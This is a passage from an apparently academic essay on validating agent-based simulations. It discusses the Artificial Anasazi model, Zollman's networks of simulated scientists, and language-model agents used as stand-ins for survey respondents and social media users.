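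Before that point, a pseudo-reality test would be a natural addition to the account. It needs no finished robot, and a program can fail it even if it satisfies everything in the designer's own model. The test still depends partly on knowledge of the target, however. Ligot and Birattari chose simulator B, and the range for their random simulators, to reproduce what real e-pucks had done. The designer of a new kind of robot would have no such record and would have to guess which features of the simulator to vary.

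## Artificial Anasazi: simulating a society that existed

Unlike the designer of a new robot, an archaeologist who simulates a past society can compare the simulation with evidence of what happened, but cannot alter the society or observe it directly. Artificial Anasazi is a well-known model of farming households in Long House Valley, in north-eastern Arizona. The Anasazi, ancestors of the modern Pueblo peoples, abandoned the valley around AD 1300. The simulated population rises and falls much as the real one seems to have done, but modellers and philosophers disagree about whether the model explains the valley's history.

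### Households, maize and drought

*Population growth and collapse in a multiagent model of the Kayenta Anasazi* (Axtell, Epstein and colleagues, 2002) combined a reconstruction of the valley's harvests with rules for its households. Tree rings provide a yearly index of drought, while sediments and pollen record slower changes in groundwater and soil. Using the relation between drought and crop yields in south-western Colorado, the team estimated how much maize each hectare of the 96-square-kilometre valley could have produced each year from 400 to 1400.

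Each agent is a household of five people that needs 800 kg of maize a year and can store two years' supply. Every April it adds its stored maize to the harvest it expects, which it bases on last year's. If the total is below 800 kg, it moves. A household with 300 kg in store and a harvest of 450 kg last year expects to have 750 kg, so it looks for new land. With 400 kg in store, it would expect to have 850 kg and stay, even if a drought were about to ruin the crop.

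A new plot must be free and be expected to yield at least 160 kg per person. If no plot qualifies, the household leaves the valley. Otherwise, it takes the qualifying plot nearest its present home and settles within a kilometre of that plot, on less productive land and as close as possible to water. New households form when daughters marry, and a household dissolves when it reaches a certain age.

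An earlier version produced far too many people. When the modellers tried to lower the population by changing the households' characteristics, it collapsed too early. In the 2002 version, they let households differ and adjusted eight parameters to fit the archaeological record. Six set the ranges for a household's age at death, the age at which it stops producing new households, and its yearly chance of producing one. The other two set the average harvest and how much harvests vary. In the best fits, the average harvest was about 60% of the reconstructed value, and the variability was 0.4 instead of 0.1.

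### Two population curves

The simulated population is too low for the first 200 years and peaks somewhat too high just after 1100. The largest discrepancy comes at the end. Everyone had left the valley soon after 1300, although in the model the land could still have fed a reduced but substantial population.

Gunaratne, Garibay and Dang (2018), in *Evolutionary model discovery of causal factors behind the socio-agricultural behavior*, cite 733.6 as the lowest error anyone had reached by adjusting the model's parameters while keeping its original rule for choosing land. They call this a root mean squared error, which would be an average, but it is a total distance over all 550 simulated years. Dividing it by the square root of 550 gives a typical error of about 31 households a year.

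The archaeological curve is an estimate too. Diamond (2002) explains in *Life with the artificial Anasazi* that the "actual" population is the number of house sites in use times five people. Axtell and colleagues count five surface rooms, or one pithouse, as one household. If families typically used six rooms, the counts based on rooms would be a fifth too high. Comparing the curve with the model might not reveal the error, because the modellers fit the average harvest to the same curve, and a slightly higher harvest would support the extra households.

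### How much do the households add?

Janssen's *Understanding Artificial Anasazi* (2009) replicated the model and compared it with a much simpler one that has no household decisions. The simpler model sets the population each year equal to the valley's carrying capacity, the number of plots that could each feed a household. Janssen found that the fit to the archaeological record depends on the two harvest parameters, which adjust this capacity, and that the agents' behaviour improves the fit only modestly. Calibrating the two models separately gave almost the same values. The best-fitting average harvest was 56% of the reconstructed harvest with agents and 54% or 56% without them, depending on how Janssen measured the error. The best-fitting harvest variability was 0.4 in every case.

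A rough calculation shows why two numbers can have such a large effect. It uses Janssen's yields for the north and middle of the valley, and assumes that soil quality is normally distributed across plots, with the harvest variability as its standard deviation. The last two columns give the share of plots that would yield at least 800 kg.

| Type of year | Reconstructed yield per hectare | Original settings | Calibrated settings |
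|---|---|---|---|
| Severe drought | 617 kg | 0.2% | 0.05% |
| Dry | 719 kg | 13% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary | 821 kg | 60% | 3% |
| Wet | 988 kg | 97% | 13% |
| Very wet | 1,153 kg | 99.9% | 27% |

With the original settings, most plots can feed a household in an ordinary year, which helps explain why the early version had too many people. The calibrated settings also make the valley more sensitive to climate. Between an ordinary year and a very wet one, the number of usable plots less than doubles under the original settings but grows more than eightfold under the calibrated ones. The harvest parameters therefore affect both the height and the shape of the population curve, before any household has made a decision.

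This weakens Axtell and colleagues' claim that differences among agents, which are hard to represent in equations, proved crucial to the model's accuracy. They introduced these differences when they recalibrated the harvest, so the improvement could have come from either change. In one of their best fits, every household had the same yearly chance of splitting. Janssen's best version gave all households the same age at death and the same end of fertility. Differences between households seem to matter much less in this model than differences between plots, which clearly matter.

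The lower harvest may still be realistic. Axtell and colleagues assume households could use only 64% of the potential yield, because they lost the rest to rodents, insects and mildew, left land fallow or kept maize for seed. They don't explain how this assumption relates to the reduction they obtained by fitting. Researchers who later continued the project said it was still unclear whether the fitted values were better estimates of real harvests or just made the curves agree.

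### Other rules for choosing land

If the model's fit comes mostly from the harvest, other household rules should fit about as well. Gunaratne and colleagues tested this by having a computer generate new rules for choosing a plot. It combined nine factors, including soil quality, last year's yield, distance and the presence of neighbours, and could also limit which plots a household knew about. In each of 20 searches, the computer tried 50 rules at a time for 100 generations, keeping and recombining the better ones. In 15 of these searches, the best rule beat the earlier record of 733.6. The table gives some of the results.

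| How a household chooses a new plot | Total error | Typical miss, in households |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest plot, earlier record | 733.6 | 31.3 |
| Best soil (two searches) | 706.3 and 728.8 | 30.1 and 31.1 |
| Highest yield last year | 714.2 | 30.5 |
| Any plot in a different zone of the valley (four searches) | 715.5 to 753.4 | 30.5 to 32.1 |
| A mixture of six factors | 687.1 | 29.3 |

The best rule improves on the nearest-plot rule by about two households a year, and part of that difference may be luck. Four searches ended with the same rule, moving to another zone, yet its scores covered more than half the range between the best and worst of the 20 winners. Because the runs involve chance, and Gunaratne and colleagues also varied the model's parameters by up to 5%, a search that keeps the lowest of thousands of scores will tend to keep lucky ones.

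They also ran a fairer test, with 100 runs for each of four rules. Three new rules, all favouring good soil, had significantly lower errors than the nearest-plot rule. The results show that the model doesn't need the assumption that closeness alone governed the choice of land, and fits somewhat better without it. Gunaratne and colleagues go too far in concluding that the results falsify this assumption, because a better fit is weak evidence of what people did, especially when such different rules fit almost equally well. For example, distance counts in favour of a plot in some of the 15 record-beating rules and against it in another.

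### Does growing a history explain it?

Axtell and colleagues claim that their environmental account "goes a long way toward explaining this history". They use "explaining" to mean specifying agents that generate, or "grow", the history. Epstein had stated the general principle as a motto, "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain its emergence." He recalled in MIT Technology Review's *Artificial Societies and Virtual Violence* that the trick was to find good rules and let them run "till they grew the true history". The team screamed with delight when an artificial settlement appeared exactly where the real Long House had been.

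Growing a pattern is demanding in that a modeller has to state every assumption precisely enough for a computer to execute. But under Epstein's motto, growing a pattern is necessary for explaining it but not sufficient. Elsewhere he says only that rules which generate a pattern are a candidate explanation, and he suggests that experiments on human behaviour could help to choose between candidates.

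Janssen's comparison poses a problem for the motto. The simpler model only counts the plots that could feed a household. It grows nothing, yet it accounts for most of the agreement with the record. If food supply limited the population, this count explains much of why it rose and fell, even though the count leaves out how families responded. The comparison therefore supports Axtell and colleagues' emphasis on the environment but weakens their case that agents are needed to show its influence.

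In *The Explanatory Potential of Artificial Societies*, the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff objects to the claim that Artificial Anasazi explains the valley's history. He contrasts it with a simulation of a car crash. Engineers can measure the car's parts and calculate the damage from well-confirmed laws of motion, so the simulation can explain why a windscreen broke. A causal explanation of the valley's history would need rules of behaviour that are true, or at least well confirmed. Artificial Anasazi's fit to the archaeological record can't confirm its rules, because indefinitely many others would fit about as well.

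He then looks for independent support and finds little. Nobody can observe the Anasazi, and they left no documents describing how they made decisions. The modellers relied on studies of later Pueblo groups and other farming societies, but research has found that attitudes to sharing and cooperation vary widely among small-scale societies, which could affect who moves or survives in a famine. Experiments on living people face a similar difficulty, because the model applies the same rules to settlers in an almost empty valley, a crowded population and a society in collapse. A rule that holds in one of these situations may fail in another.

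Grüne-Yanoff also denies that a large collection of possible explanations brings us much closer to the real one. Two or three candidates would be useful because researchers could look for evidence to decide between them, but with thousands, researchers would still have nearly all the work of finding the real explanation left to do.

The 15 rules that beat the earlier record support his main objection, although one of his own examples doesn't. He cites Axtell and colleagues as showing that a model of individuals, instead of households, fits about as well, but they had only proposed such a model. When researchers later built one, the population usually grew exponentially and then crashed, and changing the harvest parameters had no effect on the results. The researchers thought they had accidentally disconnected population growth from the food supply when they added individual births and deaths.

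This failure suggests a limit to the objection, because a large set of rival models can still be informative if they share a feature and models without it fail. The successful versions of Artificial Anasazi use different rules for how families chose land, but in all of them the harvest limits the number of households. That shared feature has better support than any one of those rules, though the support is still moderate because the searches changed only one part of the model and the version without the link to food was unfinished.

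Grüne-Yanoff allows simulations a lesser role, which he calls potential functional explanation. Such an explanation identifies a function that something in the system must perform, without identifying what performs it. His example is an early climate model that became unstable after about four simulated weeks. The modellers stabilised it by assuming that the atmosphere loses no kinetic energy, which is false because of friction. The assumption stood in for whatever keeps the real atmosphere stable, though it couldn't describe a real cause. He denies even this role to Artificial Anasazi, because nothing in the model performs the function of making the last inhabitants leave.

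### Mechanisms and predictions

Defenders of agent-based modelling reply that Grüne-Yanoff demands too much. Social scientists almost never know every cause of an event, and their data are nearly always incomplete, so his standard would rule out causal explanation in most of social science. They prefer an account in which explaining something means identifying its mechanism, that is, the things involved and what they do to produce it. For example, someone can explain a financial crisis by pointing to risky mortgage lending without listing every other cause.

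They are right that an explanation can be partial. But Grüne-Yanoff's objection is mainly about evidence, and even a partial explanation has to identify a mechanism that was at work. In Long House Valley, the best candidate is that food shortages limited the number of households. Tree rings provide evidence of drought independent of the population curve, and people need to eat. There is no comparable evidence that a hungry household moved to the nearest free plot, and the model's fit to the population curve can't provide it. As a mechanistic explanation, Artificial Anasazi is therefore more convincing about how harvests limited the population than about the household decisions that made it an agent-based model.

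Prediction could offer a way to choose between mechanisms. Thompson and Derr (2009), in *Contra Epstein, Good Explanations Predict*, argue that Epstein contradicts centuries of scientific practice by giving the ability to predict only a minor role in judging an explanation. They suspect that his view comes from a mistaken fear that agent-based models need defending against the complaint that they don't forecast events. They use "prediction" broadly, so that the theory of plate tectonics predicts that earthquakes happen even if nobody can use it to say on which day.

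Modellers can test a model of a vanished society against evidence they didn't use to fit it. Axtell and colleagues could have fitted theirs to the years before 1100 and compared it with the record of the next two centuries, or applied it unchanged to a neighbouring region. Instead, they fitted the parameters to the whole period, so the model's agreement with the record doesn't show how well it would do on unfamiliar data.

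Settlement locations come closer to a real prediction, because the model was fitted only to total population. Simulated settlements cluster along the boundaries between the valley's zones, as the real ones did, and move north over time. The rules almost guarantee the clustering, because they require each household to live within a kilometre of its field but in a less productive zone. The northward movement is better evidence, since no rule involves north, but Axtell and colleagues give no measure of how closely it matches the archaeological record.

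The model's clearest implication about the period after 1300 is that some people could have stayed, but nobody did. Axtell and colleagues use this mismatch to estimate how strongly social factors drew or pushed people away. They also suggest that disease may have killed more people than the model allows for, or that the remaining community was too small to keep up its institutions. Any of these explanations may be right. But if a match counts as evidence for environmental causes and a mismatch as evidence for social ones, no population curve could count against the model. To infer that social factors mattered, we need separate evidence that the model's estimate of food after 1300 is accurate.

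### Why two matching curves are not enough

Graebner (2018), in *How to Relate Models to Reality?*, divides validation into four kinds, which makes it easier to see where the evidence for Artificial Anasazi is strong and where it is missing. He treats verification separately. Verifying Artificial Anasazi was not trivial, since Janssen found that the published description had households eating their stores monthly while the code ran in yearly steps.

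*Input validation* means checking whether the model starts from realistic assumptions about its target. Artificial Anasazi does well on climate and soil, but less well on the harvest parameters, because researchers chose those to match the output.

*Process validation* means checking whether the mechanisms in the model resemble those in the target. Researchers can rarely observe mechanisms directly, so they rely on experts, experiments or detailed tracing of events. Process validation is the weakest part of the case for Artificial Anasazi, and Graebner uses the model to illustrate how little a good fit can explain without it.

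Comparing the curves is *descriptive output validation*, a check of how well a model reproduces existing data. Graebner says success here may mislead because a model with many adjustable parameters can overfit its data, as the evolved robot networks overfitted their simulator, and because different mechanisms can produce the same result, which he calls equifinality. Artificial Anasazi has eight adjustable parameters and only one population history to fit, and Gunaratne and colleagues found alternative mechanisms that also fit it.

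*Predictive output validation* avoids the first problem by fitting the model to some of the data and testing it on the rest. It doesn't fully solve the second, because a model can predict well without explaining, even if Thompson and Derr are right that good explanations predict. Graebner points out that Babylonian astronomers predicted eclipses very accurately without understanding what caused them.

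The four tests don't specify how good a result has to be. Axtell and colleagues say that their model "closely reproduces" the main features of the valley's history. Grüne-Yanoff looked at the same curves and judged that even the best run does not replicate the findings accurately. Both read the graph correctly but disagree about how close the match has to be, and the modellers had not published a standard in advance.

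Anzola argues that such standards depend partly on the research community. Modellers learn from people they regard as authorities which tests to run and which assumptions need defending. Reviewers may accept an interaction that is already standard in a field without comment, but ask for data or theory to support a new one. Graebner likewise notes that economists tend to value simplicity, while historians prefer explanations with several layers. An economist might therefore accept the nearest-plot rule as a useful simplification, while an archaeologist would want evidence from the valley.

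Anzola doubts that standard checklists and reporting formats can capture all these judgements, but such tools can still help other researchers see which assumptions a model depends on. It took a replication to show how little the household rules contributed. Janssen's comparison is a useful minimum test for researchers in any field. If a model with agents fits barely better than a count of usable plots, its fit is poor evidence for the rules it gives those agents.

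### What control of the model would justify

If Primiero's minimal account extended to natural agents, which he leaves open, Artificial Anasazi would probably satisfy it. The program is usable, and households, plots and harvests are suitable variables for questions about population. It could also be valid in Primiero's sense, since its results fall within an admissible margin of the right values. Researchers can also control it. They found which parameters lower the population, and they brought the simulated curve closer to the archaeological one.

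On that basis, the account would justify some claims about the model. One is that these household rules, together with a reduced and more variable harvest, are enough to produce a curve like the recorded one, which is at most a how-possibly explanation. Another is that several other rules are also enough. The account would not justify the claim that Anasazi families moved to the nearest plot or that they preferred good soil.

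The researchers used their control over the model to produce the match, so better control wouldn't close this gap. With enough adjustment, researchers could make any sufficiently flexible model agree with the record, whether or not its rules were true.

To find out how the Anasazi chose their fields, researchers need evidence that wasn't used to tune the model. Storage rooms may indicate how much maize a household kept. Trial plots in the valley could test the reduced harvest, and traces of old fields might show whether families moved to the nearest land or the best land. Any of these could provide evidence against a rule that fits the population curve perfectly.

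## Simulated scientists: results about an idealised community

Artificial Anasazi was built to reproduce a real population curve. Philosophers of science also build agent-based models, with scientists as the agents, but most of these models represent no particular community. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007) presents one of the best known. In its simulations, communities whose members saw fewer of one another's results were more likely to settle on the truth, but they took longer. In Zollman's model, unlike in the trust network, one of the two answers is right, so agreement on the wrong one counts as a failure.

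### Four researchers and two treatments

Each researcher chooses between an old treatment, whose success rate everyone knows, and a new one that may be better or worse. Only trying the new treatment produces evidence about it. A researcher's belief is the probability they give to the new treatment being better, and they use the new treatment if that probability is above 0.5. After each round, they update their belief by Bayes' rule on their own results and those of their neighbours in a network.

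In Zollman's example, researchers A, B, C and D start with beliefs of 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66, so only C and D try the new treatment. The new treatment is better, but both get slightly discouraging results. Each result has a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse, so under Bayes' rule it multiplies the odds that the new treatment is better by 0.4/0.6, or two-thirds. D's odds start at 0.66/0.34 = 1.94, and the two results reduce them to 0.86, a belief of 0.463.

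| Researcher | Belief at the start | After seeing both results | After seeing only their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.180 | 0.33 (no result) |
| B | 0.49 | 0.299 | 0.49 (no result) |
| C | 0.51 | 0.316 | 0.410 |
| D | 0.66 | 0.463 | 0.564 |

If everyone sees both results, all four use the old treatment from then on. Nobody produces more evidence, so the community never returns to the better treatment. The chance of this happening in the first round is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If D had not seen C's result, D would have tried the new treatment again, and one encouraging result would have restored D's belief to 0.66.

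The risk is larger if the rounds continue with results of the same strength. Let R be the probability of the results so far if the new treatment is worse, divided by their probability if it is better. R starts at 1. A discouraging result multiplies it by 3/2 and an encouraging one by 2/3. Since the new treatment is better, each result has a 40% chance of being discouraging. The average factor is 0.4 × 3/2 + 0.6 × 2/3 = 1, so the expected value of R stays at 1. With full sharing, the last researcher gives up when R reaches 9/4; otherwise, R shrinks towards zero. The probability of giving up, times 9/4, must therefore equal 1, so these four researchers eventually abandon the better treatment in four histories out of nine.

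### Cycles, wheels and complete networks

Zollman simulated communities of up to about ten researchers with random starting beliefs, and always made the new treatment better than the old one. In a cycle, each researcher sees the results of two neighbours. A wheel is a cycle with one more researcher linked to everyone, and in a complete network everyone sees everyone's results. A run ended when all the researchers had gone back to the old treatment or all were more than 99.99% sure that the new one was better.

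Across 10,000 runs of each network, the cycle succeeded most often and the complete network least often, with the wheel in between. The order for speed was the reverse. Zollman then tried every possible network of six researchers. Their success rates ranged from roughly 80% to 90%, and average times to success from a few hundred rounds to more than a thousand. The share of possible links that a network contained predicted its reliability better than any other common measure. Four of the five most reliable networks had so few links that removing any one link would have split the network in two.

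Sparse networks do better because a run of unlucky results reaches fewer researchers. In a smaller comparison, Zollman looked at cases where only one researcher was still using the new treatment. That researcher was almost three times as likely to abandon it in the next round in a complete network as in the most reliable six-person network.

The benefit exists only if the new treatment is better. If the old one is better, every community ends up using it, but the sparse ones take longer. Scientists don't know in advance which case they are in, so they would have to weigh the chance of keeping a good new treatment from being abandoned against the extra time they might spend on a bad one.

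### Where the benefit disappears

Zollman wrote that the order of the three networks stayed the same for any setting of the parameters. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, tested this claim over a much wider range of settings. In Zollman's simulations, the old treatment succeeded 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%, and each researcher ran 1,000 trials a round. Rosenstock and colleagues raised the new treatment's success rate to as much as 70%, varied the number of trials from 1 to 6,000, used communities of 4 to 100 researchers, and ran the simulation at least 10,000 times for each setting.

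The table shows the results for ten researchers with 1,000 trials each. Its middle columns give the calculated chance that the new treatment fails more often than it succeeds, in one researcher's batch of trials and in five pooled batches.

| Success rate of the new treatment | One batch misleads | Five pooled batches mislead | Advantage of the cycle over the complete network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50.1% | 46% | 44% | Largest of the three |
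| 51% | 25% | 8% | Under 2 percentage points |
| 52.5% | 5% | 0.02% | None |

At 50.1%, pooling hardly helps, because even 5,000 trials give the right answer only slightly more often than a coin toss would. At 52.5%, five researchers who pool their results are almost never misled, so the cycle, which limits the spread of misleading results, slows them down for no gain.

Sparse communication helps most when treatments differ very little in success rate, which is an unusual setting for medicine. A researcher who starts undecided about whether a treatment's success rate is 50.1% or 49.9% needs about 1.15 million trials, on average, to become 99.99% sure. Choosing the wrong treatment causes one extra failure per thousand patients. This can matter if a treatment is used widely enough, but few research communities spend their time on differences this small.

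The benefit also shrinks as the community grows. With 100 researchers and the original success rates, the complete network succeeded in 99.12% of runs and the cycle in 100%. The complete network took 20 rounds on average, compared with 1,977 for the cycle. Rosenstock and colleagues attribute the high success rates of large communities to the amount of information their members receive.

The argument about R suggests another reason. In a complete network everyone has the same evidence, so the community gives up only when its most optimistic member does. If that member starts with belief b, the chance of giving up is at most (1 − b)/b. Averaged over random starting beliefs, this limit is about 1/(n − 1) for n researchers, or 20% for six and 1.0% for a hundred. Both limits fit the simulations, in which the least reliable six-person networks failed in just under 20% of runs and the complete network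 of 100 failed in 0.88%. So large communities seem to be safe mainly because someone in them starts out nearly certain that the new treatment is better. Such a person is likely to be present when starting beliefs are drawn evenly between 0 and 1, but a real community of 100 might not have one.

The same argument explains why sparse networks helped more when researchers made fewer trials per round. R rises in small steps when batches are small, so it only just passes the point at which the last researcher gives up. With large batches it tends to jump well past that point, and because its average has to stay at 1, it must get there less often.

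Rosenstock and colleagues never found a setting in which the complete network was more reliable, so communicating less may still have a benefit elsewhere that is too small to detect. But they doubt that it is a good remedy even when it works, which is when good data are scarce. Scientists could instead demand more data before they abandon a theory, or continue to test both theories.

### Other ways to keep a theory alive

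Later models support this doubt. A community is protected when someone keeps testing the new treatment for long enough, and a sparse network is only one way to achieve that. Zollman's own 2010 model allowed a range of possible success rates and stopped after 10,000 rounds. When its researchers started with very firm beliefs, the complete network did better than the cycle, because nobody gave up early and wider sharing helped them agree before the simulation ended.

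In a 2016 model by Kummerfeld and Zollman, researchers sometimes try the option they currently think is worse. Rosenstock and colleagues report that when researchers did this 5% of the time, those in the cycle earned more on average than those in the complete network, but they earned less at 35%. Both differences shrank when the better option was easier to recognise.

Daniel Frey and Dunja Šešelja changed the researchers' decision rule in 2020. In *What Kind of Explanations Do We Get from Agent-Based Models*, Šešelja (2022) reports that they found the cycle loses its advantage, even when the problem is hard, if researchers are cautious about dropping their current theory. Letting researchers criticise one another's work helped the complete network catch up only if they were also cautious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a fully connected community of cautious researchers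 can outperform less connected ones.

Šešelja and other colleagues built a model that represents theories as sets of arguments that attack and defend one another. Researchers who find an argument for their own theory can also discover a problem in a rival one. In this model, better-connected communities performed better under a variety of conditions, partly because poorly connected researchers missed relevant criticisms.

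Experiments with people have similarly divided results. In two studies, groups solving problems over a computer network did better with fewer connections between members, while in a third, from 2012, they did better with more. According to Šešelja, the first two studies required participants to choose between using a known solution and searching for a new one, and the third relaxed that requirement.

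### Possible, but under what conditions?

A how-possibly explanation is an account of how something could come about, whether or not it did. Zollman's model seems to provide one, in which a community abandons the better of two theories because its members share their results too widely. Šešelja argues that this explanation is less informative than it seems, because we can't apply it to a real case without knowing the conditions under which sharing has this effect. We cannot learn these conditions from the original model. It assumes a certain number of researchers and a certain rule for changing theories, among other things, but a reader cannot tell which of these assumptions matter to the result.

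She calls such an explanation epistemically opaque. We may not know how far the result extends beyond the settings that produced it, even if the program is short and someone has checked every line, so this opacity differs from opacity in Humphreys's sense.

The main remedy is robustness analysis, which means changing a model to see whether its result survives. Modellers can change the numbers, as Rosenstock and colleagues did, or the assumptions, as Frey and Šešelja did when they made researchers cautious. They can also build a different kind of model of the same phenomenon, such as the one based on arguments. A single model can't reveal which of its assumptions matter, so Šešelja recommends comparing a whole class of models. From the comparison she derives a narrower claim. Widely shared results can cause a community to abandon the better theory too early if:

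- the problem is hard, in the sense that the theories are nearly equal or data are scarce
- nothing else, such as stubbornness, keeps both theories alive
- work on one theory yields no evidence about the other.

She adds that further conditions may turn up. The models in which the effect vanished were the most useful, since each revealed a condition the effect depends on. Agreement between models is harder to interpret if they share an assumption, as the two Kilobot models did. Several models of different kinds reproduced Zollman's result, but all of them, like the two experiments that favoured sparse groups, involved a forced choice between using old ideas and looking for new ones.

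Robustness analysis also can't show that the conditions hold anywhere. Šešelja, in *Exploring Scientific Inquiry via Agent-Based Modeling*, points out that someone still has to translate the model's parameters into facts about a real field, such as how many people work in it and who reads whose papers. She nevertheless considers Zollman's model valuable without this link, as a proof of possibility in debates about scientific rationality. This is reasonable, because the model needs to provide only one counterexample, typical or not, to refute the claim that rational researchers always do better as a group when they share everything.

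### A test against the history of ulcers

In a 2010 paper, Zollman applied the model to research on peptic ulcers. Doctors had long considered both excess acid and bacteria as possible causes. In 1954 a large study found no bacteria in the stomach, and most researchers dropped the bacterial hypothesis until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived it in the 1980s. Zollman suggested that the research might have gone better if fewer people had read the 1954 study.

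Šešelja (2026), in *Agent-Based Modeling as a Philosophical Method*, presents a test of this application, which she developed with Frey and Christian Straßer. They picked out the runs that ended in agreement on the worse theory, and then, among these, the ones that resembled the ulcer case because both theories had kept supporters for much of the run. They measured how well a type of network explains each outcome with the formula

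(P(h|e) − P(h|not e)) / (P(h|e) + P(h|not e))

Here e is the outcome, h is the type of network, and P(h|e) is the share of runs with that outcome that used that network. In an invented example, 1,000 runs use a complete network and 1,000 use a cycle. If 200 of the complete runs and 100 of the cycle runs end in the wrong agreement, the complete network scores 0.17 as an explanation of that outcome. If ten runs of each kind resemble the ulcer case, the complete network's score for that outcome is zero, because a run that resembles the ulcer case is equally likely to have used either network.

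In the real test, the model explained agreement on a wrong answer in general, but not in the runs that resembled the ulcer case. This makes sense because full sharing causes harm by ending disagreement early, and the disagreement over ulcers lasted decades. Šešelja also cites historical work she co-authored that rejects the usual story about the 1954 study. The model could therefore be right about what is possible without explaining anything about its best-known example.

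### One program, several arguments

Michelini and Šešelja offer a general way to sort out such cases. If models are vehicles of argumentation, as they propose, nobody can assess one without first identifying its purpose. Exploration, explanation and prediction call for different standards of justification. Applied to Zollman's program, their approach gives different verdicts on different arguments:

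| Purpose | Claim | What would justify it | Is that available? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | Sharing everything can harm a community of rational researchers | Correct code and a sensible interpretation | Yes |
| Explanation | Ulcer researchers went wrong because they shared too much | Evidence that this mechanism was at work | No, and the 2026 test counts against it |
| Prediction | A certain field will do better if its members share less | Success on communities not used to build the model | No |

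Primiero's minimal account also limits claims by purpose. Primiero begins with a system that somebody intends to build and asks whether the simulation is usable and suitable for designing it, whereas Michelini and Šešelja begin with an argument and ask what the model contributes to it. On their approach, the same program can be good enough for one argument and useless for another, while Primiero's account allows that both the program and the model may change during the work.

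The difference matters when the same code is used to design something. Suppose an engineer has ten programs that send data over a network. Each can use an old route with a known success rate or a new one that may be slightly better or worse. The engineer writes Zollman's updating rule into the programs, sets their starting beliefs and decides which of them exchange results. Most of the conditions that Šešelja had to work out by comparing models hold here because the engineer imposed them. If programs linked in a cycle find the better route more often over 10,000 runs, and there is time to wait, the engineer has a good reason to link them that way.

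The reason is still incomplete, because the engineer does not control the routes. Their success rates never change in the simulation, but traffic on the real network may vary from hour to hour. If it does, programs that have all gone back to the old route will not detect when the new one improves. The engineer can measure the routes to find out whether this is a problem. The engineer can also avoid the trap altogether by making every program test the other route regularly and share all its results, and should compare that design with the cycle before removing any links.

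Michelini and Šešelja's framework could cover this case if a design proposal is treated as another kind of argument. Its premise that the agents follow the rule is then true by construction. The corresponding premise about scientists is an empirical claim, and probably false for many of them. Scientists may be stubborn or cautious, and may learn about a rival theory while working on their own. Anyone advising a real field to communicate less would have to find out which of these apply to it. The advice could harm a field of stubborn researchers, since in Zollman's 2010 simulations researchers with firm beliefs and few links often failed to agree before the simulation ended.

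## Populations of language-model agents

The engineer with ten routing programs could write Zollman's updating rule into each of them. An engineer can't do this with agents built from a large language model, which is a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. The engineer decides what text each agent receives and what happens to its reply, but the model computes that reply using billions of numbers set during training.

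In a typical simulation, the program assembles a prompt, which is a text containing the rules of the situation, a description of the agent (its persona) and the agent's memories. The program sends the prompt to the model, extracts an action from the reply, computes the consequences and adds them to the agents' memories. The model usually generates words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different actions. The designer writes the prompts and specifies the form of the memory and the interaction protocol, which determines who meets whom and what they may do. Nobody writes the function that turns a situation into an action, whereas in Schelling's model that function is a single sentence about neighbours.

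Some researchers use language-model agents as stand-ins for people. Others study the agents themselves, since groups of them increasingly work together in real applications. The same program could serve both purposes, but each purpose requires different evidence.

### Agents that stand for people

In *Generative Agents* (2023), Park and colleagues put 25 language-model agents in a simulated town for two days of game time. The agents spread news among themselves, and the number of pairs who knew each other rose from about 50 to 222, out of a possible 300. The researchers mainly evaluated whether the agents' behaviour was believable.

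The group's next study, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), based agents on interviews with 1,052 people and compared the agents with those people. According to *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), the agents reproduced participants' answers to a social survey 85% as accurately as the participants themselves did two weeks later. The 85% is relative to how consistently people repeat their own answers. If people repeat 80% of their answers, an agent that matches 68% of their original answers scores 85%. The agents answered separately, so the result doesn't show how they would behave as a group.

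Later tests show why a simple baseline matters. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) used a small language model to predict how different groups would answer survey questions. The error is the share of answers that would have to move to another option for the predicted distribution to match the real one. The table gives errors for questions that the developers held back from training, though the model was trained on other questions from the same surveys.

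| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Give every group the national figure | 5.6% |
| Statistical model using demographic data | 5.1% |
| Small language model | 4.5% |

The language model is better than the alternatives, but a prediction that ignored the differences between groups would come fairly close. On new questions, its error was 4.7%, while two much larger models, Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, had errors of 3.7% and 3.3%. The small model was better than the statistical model at predicting the direction in which a group differs, scoring 84.3% compared with 76.8%, where a prediction of no difference counted as half right.

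Other researchers check behaviour that a survey can't capture. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) reruns published experiments with agents instead of human participants, and finds that current agents fail to act like humans in specific ways. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) compares generated comments with what real users wrote. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes a test, with 3,200 participants across 16 identities, of whether a model told to adopt an identity sounds more like members of that group or like outsiders imagining them. The difference matters because a stereotype may seem believable to people outside the group.

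### How researchers validated 35 simulations

Researchers who simulate interacting agents also compare their simulations with human data, but not consistently. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, reviewed 35 studies in which language-model agents interacted and were meant to represent human behaviour. They excluded the interview-based agents because those did not influence one another. The table shows the main validation methods, and some studies used more than one.

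| Main method | Studies |
|---|---|
| Resemblance to well-known social patterns | 14 |
| Comparison with human data | 12 |
| Judgement by experts, paid raters or language models | 12 |
| Comparison with earlier models | 2 |
| Internal consistency | 1 |

Of the 35 studies, roughly half included some objective comparison with outside evidence, but 15 relied entirely on subjective assessments. Some used one language model to judge whether another's output was realistic. Most studies reported a single run, even though the agents' replies vary by chance.

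Larooij and Törnberg ask for evidence that fits the purpose of the simulation. If researchers want to know how a change to a social network's algorithm affects what people share, they should compare how agents and people share. Matching the style of real posts does little to support a claim about sharing. One study in their review reproduced the tendency of early likes to attract more likes, but the effect was stronger among the agents than among people. Checking only whether the effect appeared would have missed this difference.

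Larooij and Törnberg conclude that language models may worsen the old problems of validating agent-based models. A simple model like Schelling's can isolate a mechanism because readers can see everything in it. A detailed model can give readers reason to trust it by matching data. Simulations with language models risk having neither advantage, though Larooij and Törnberg think they may be useful for generating ideas at an early stage.

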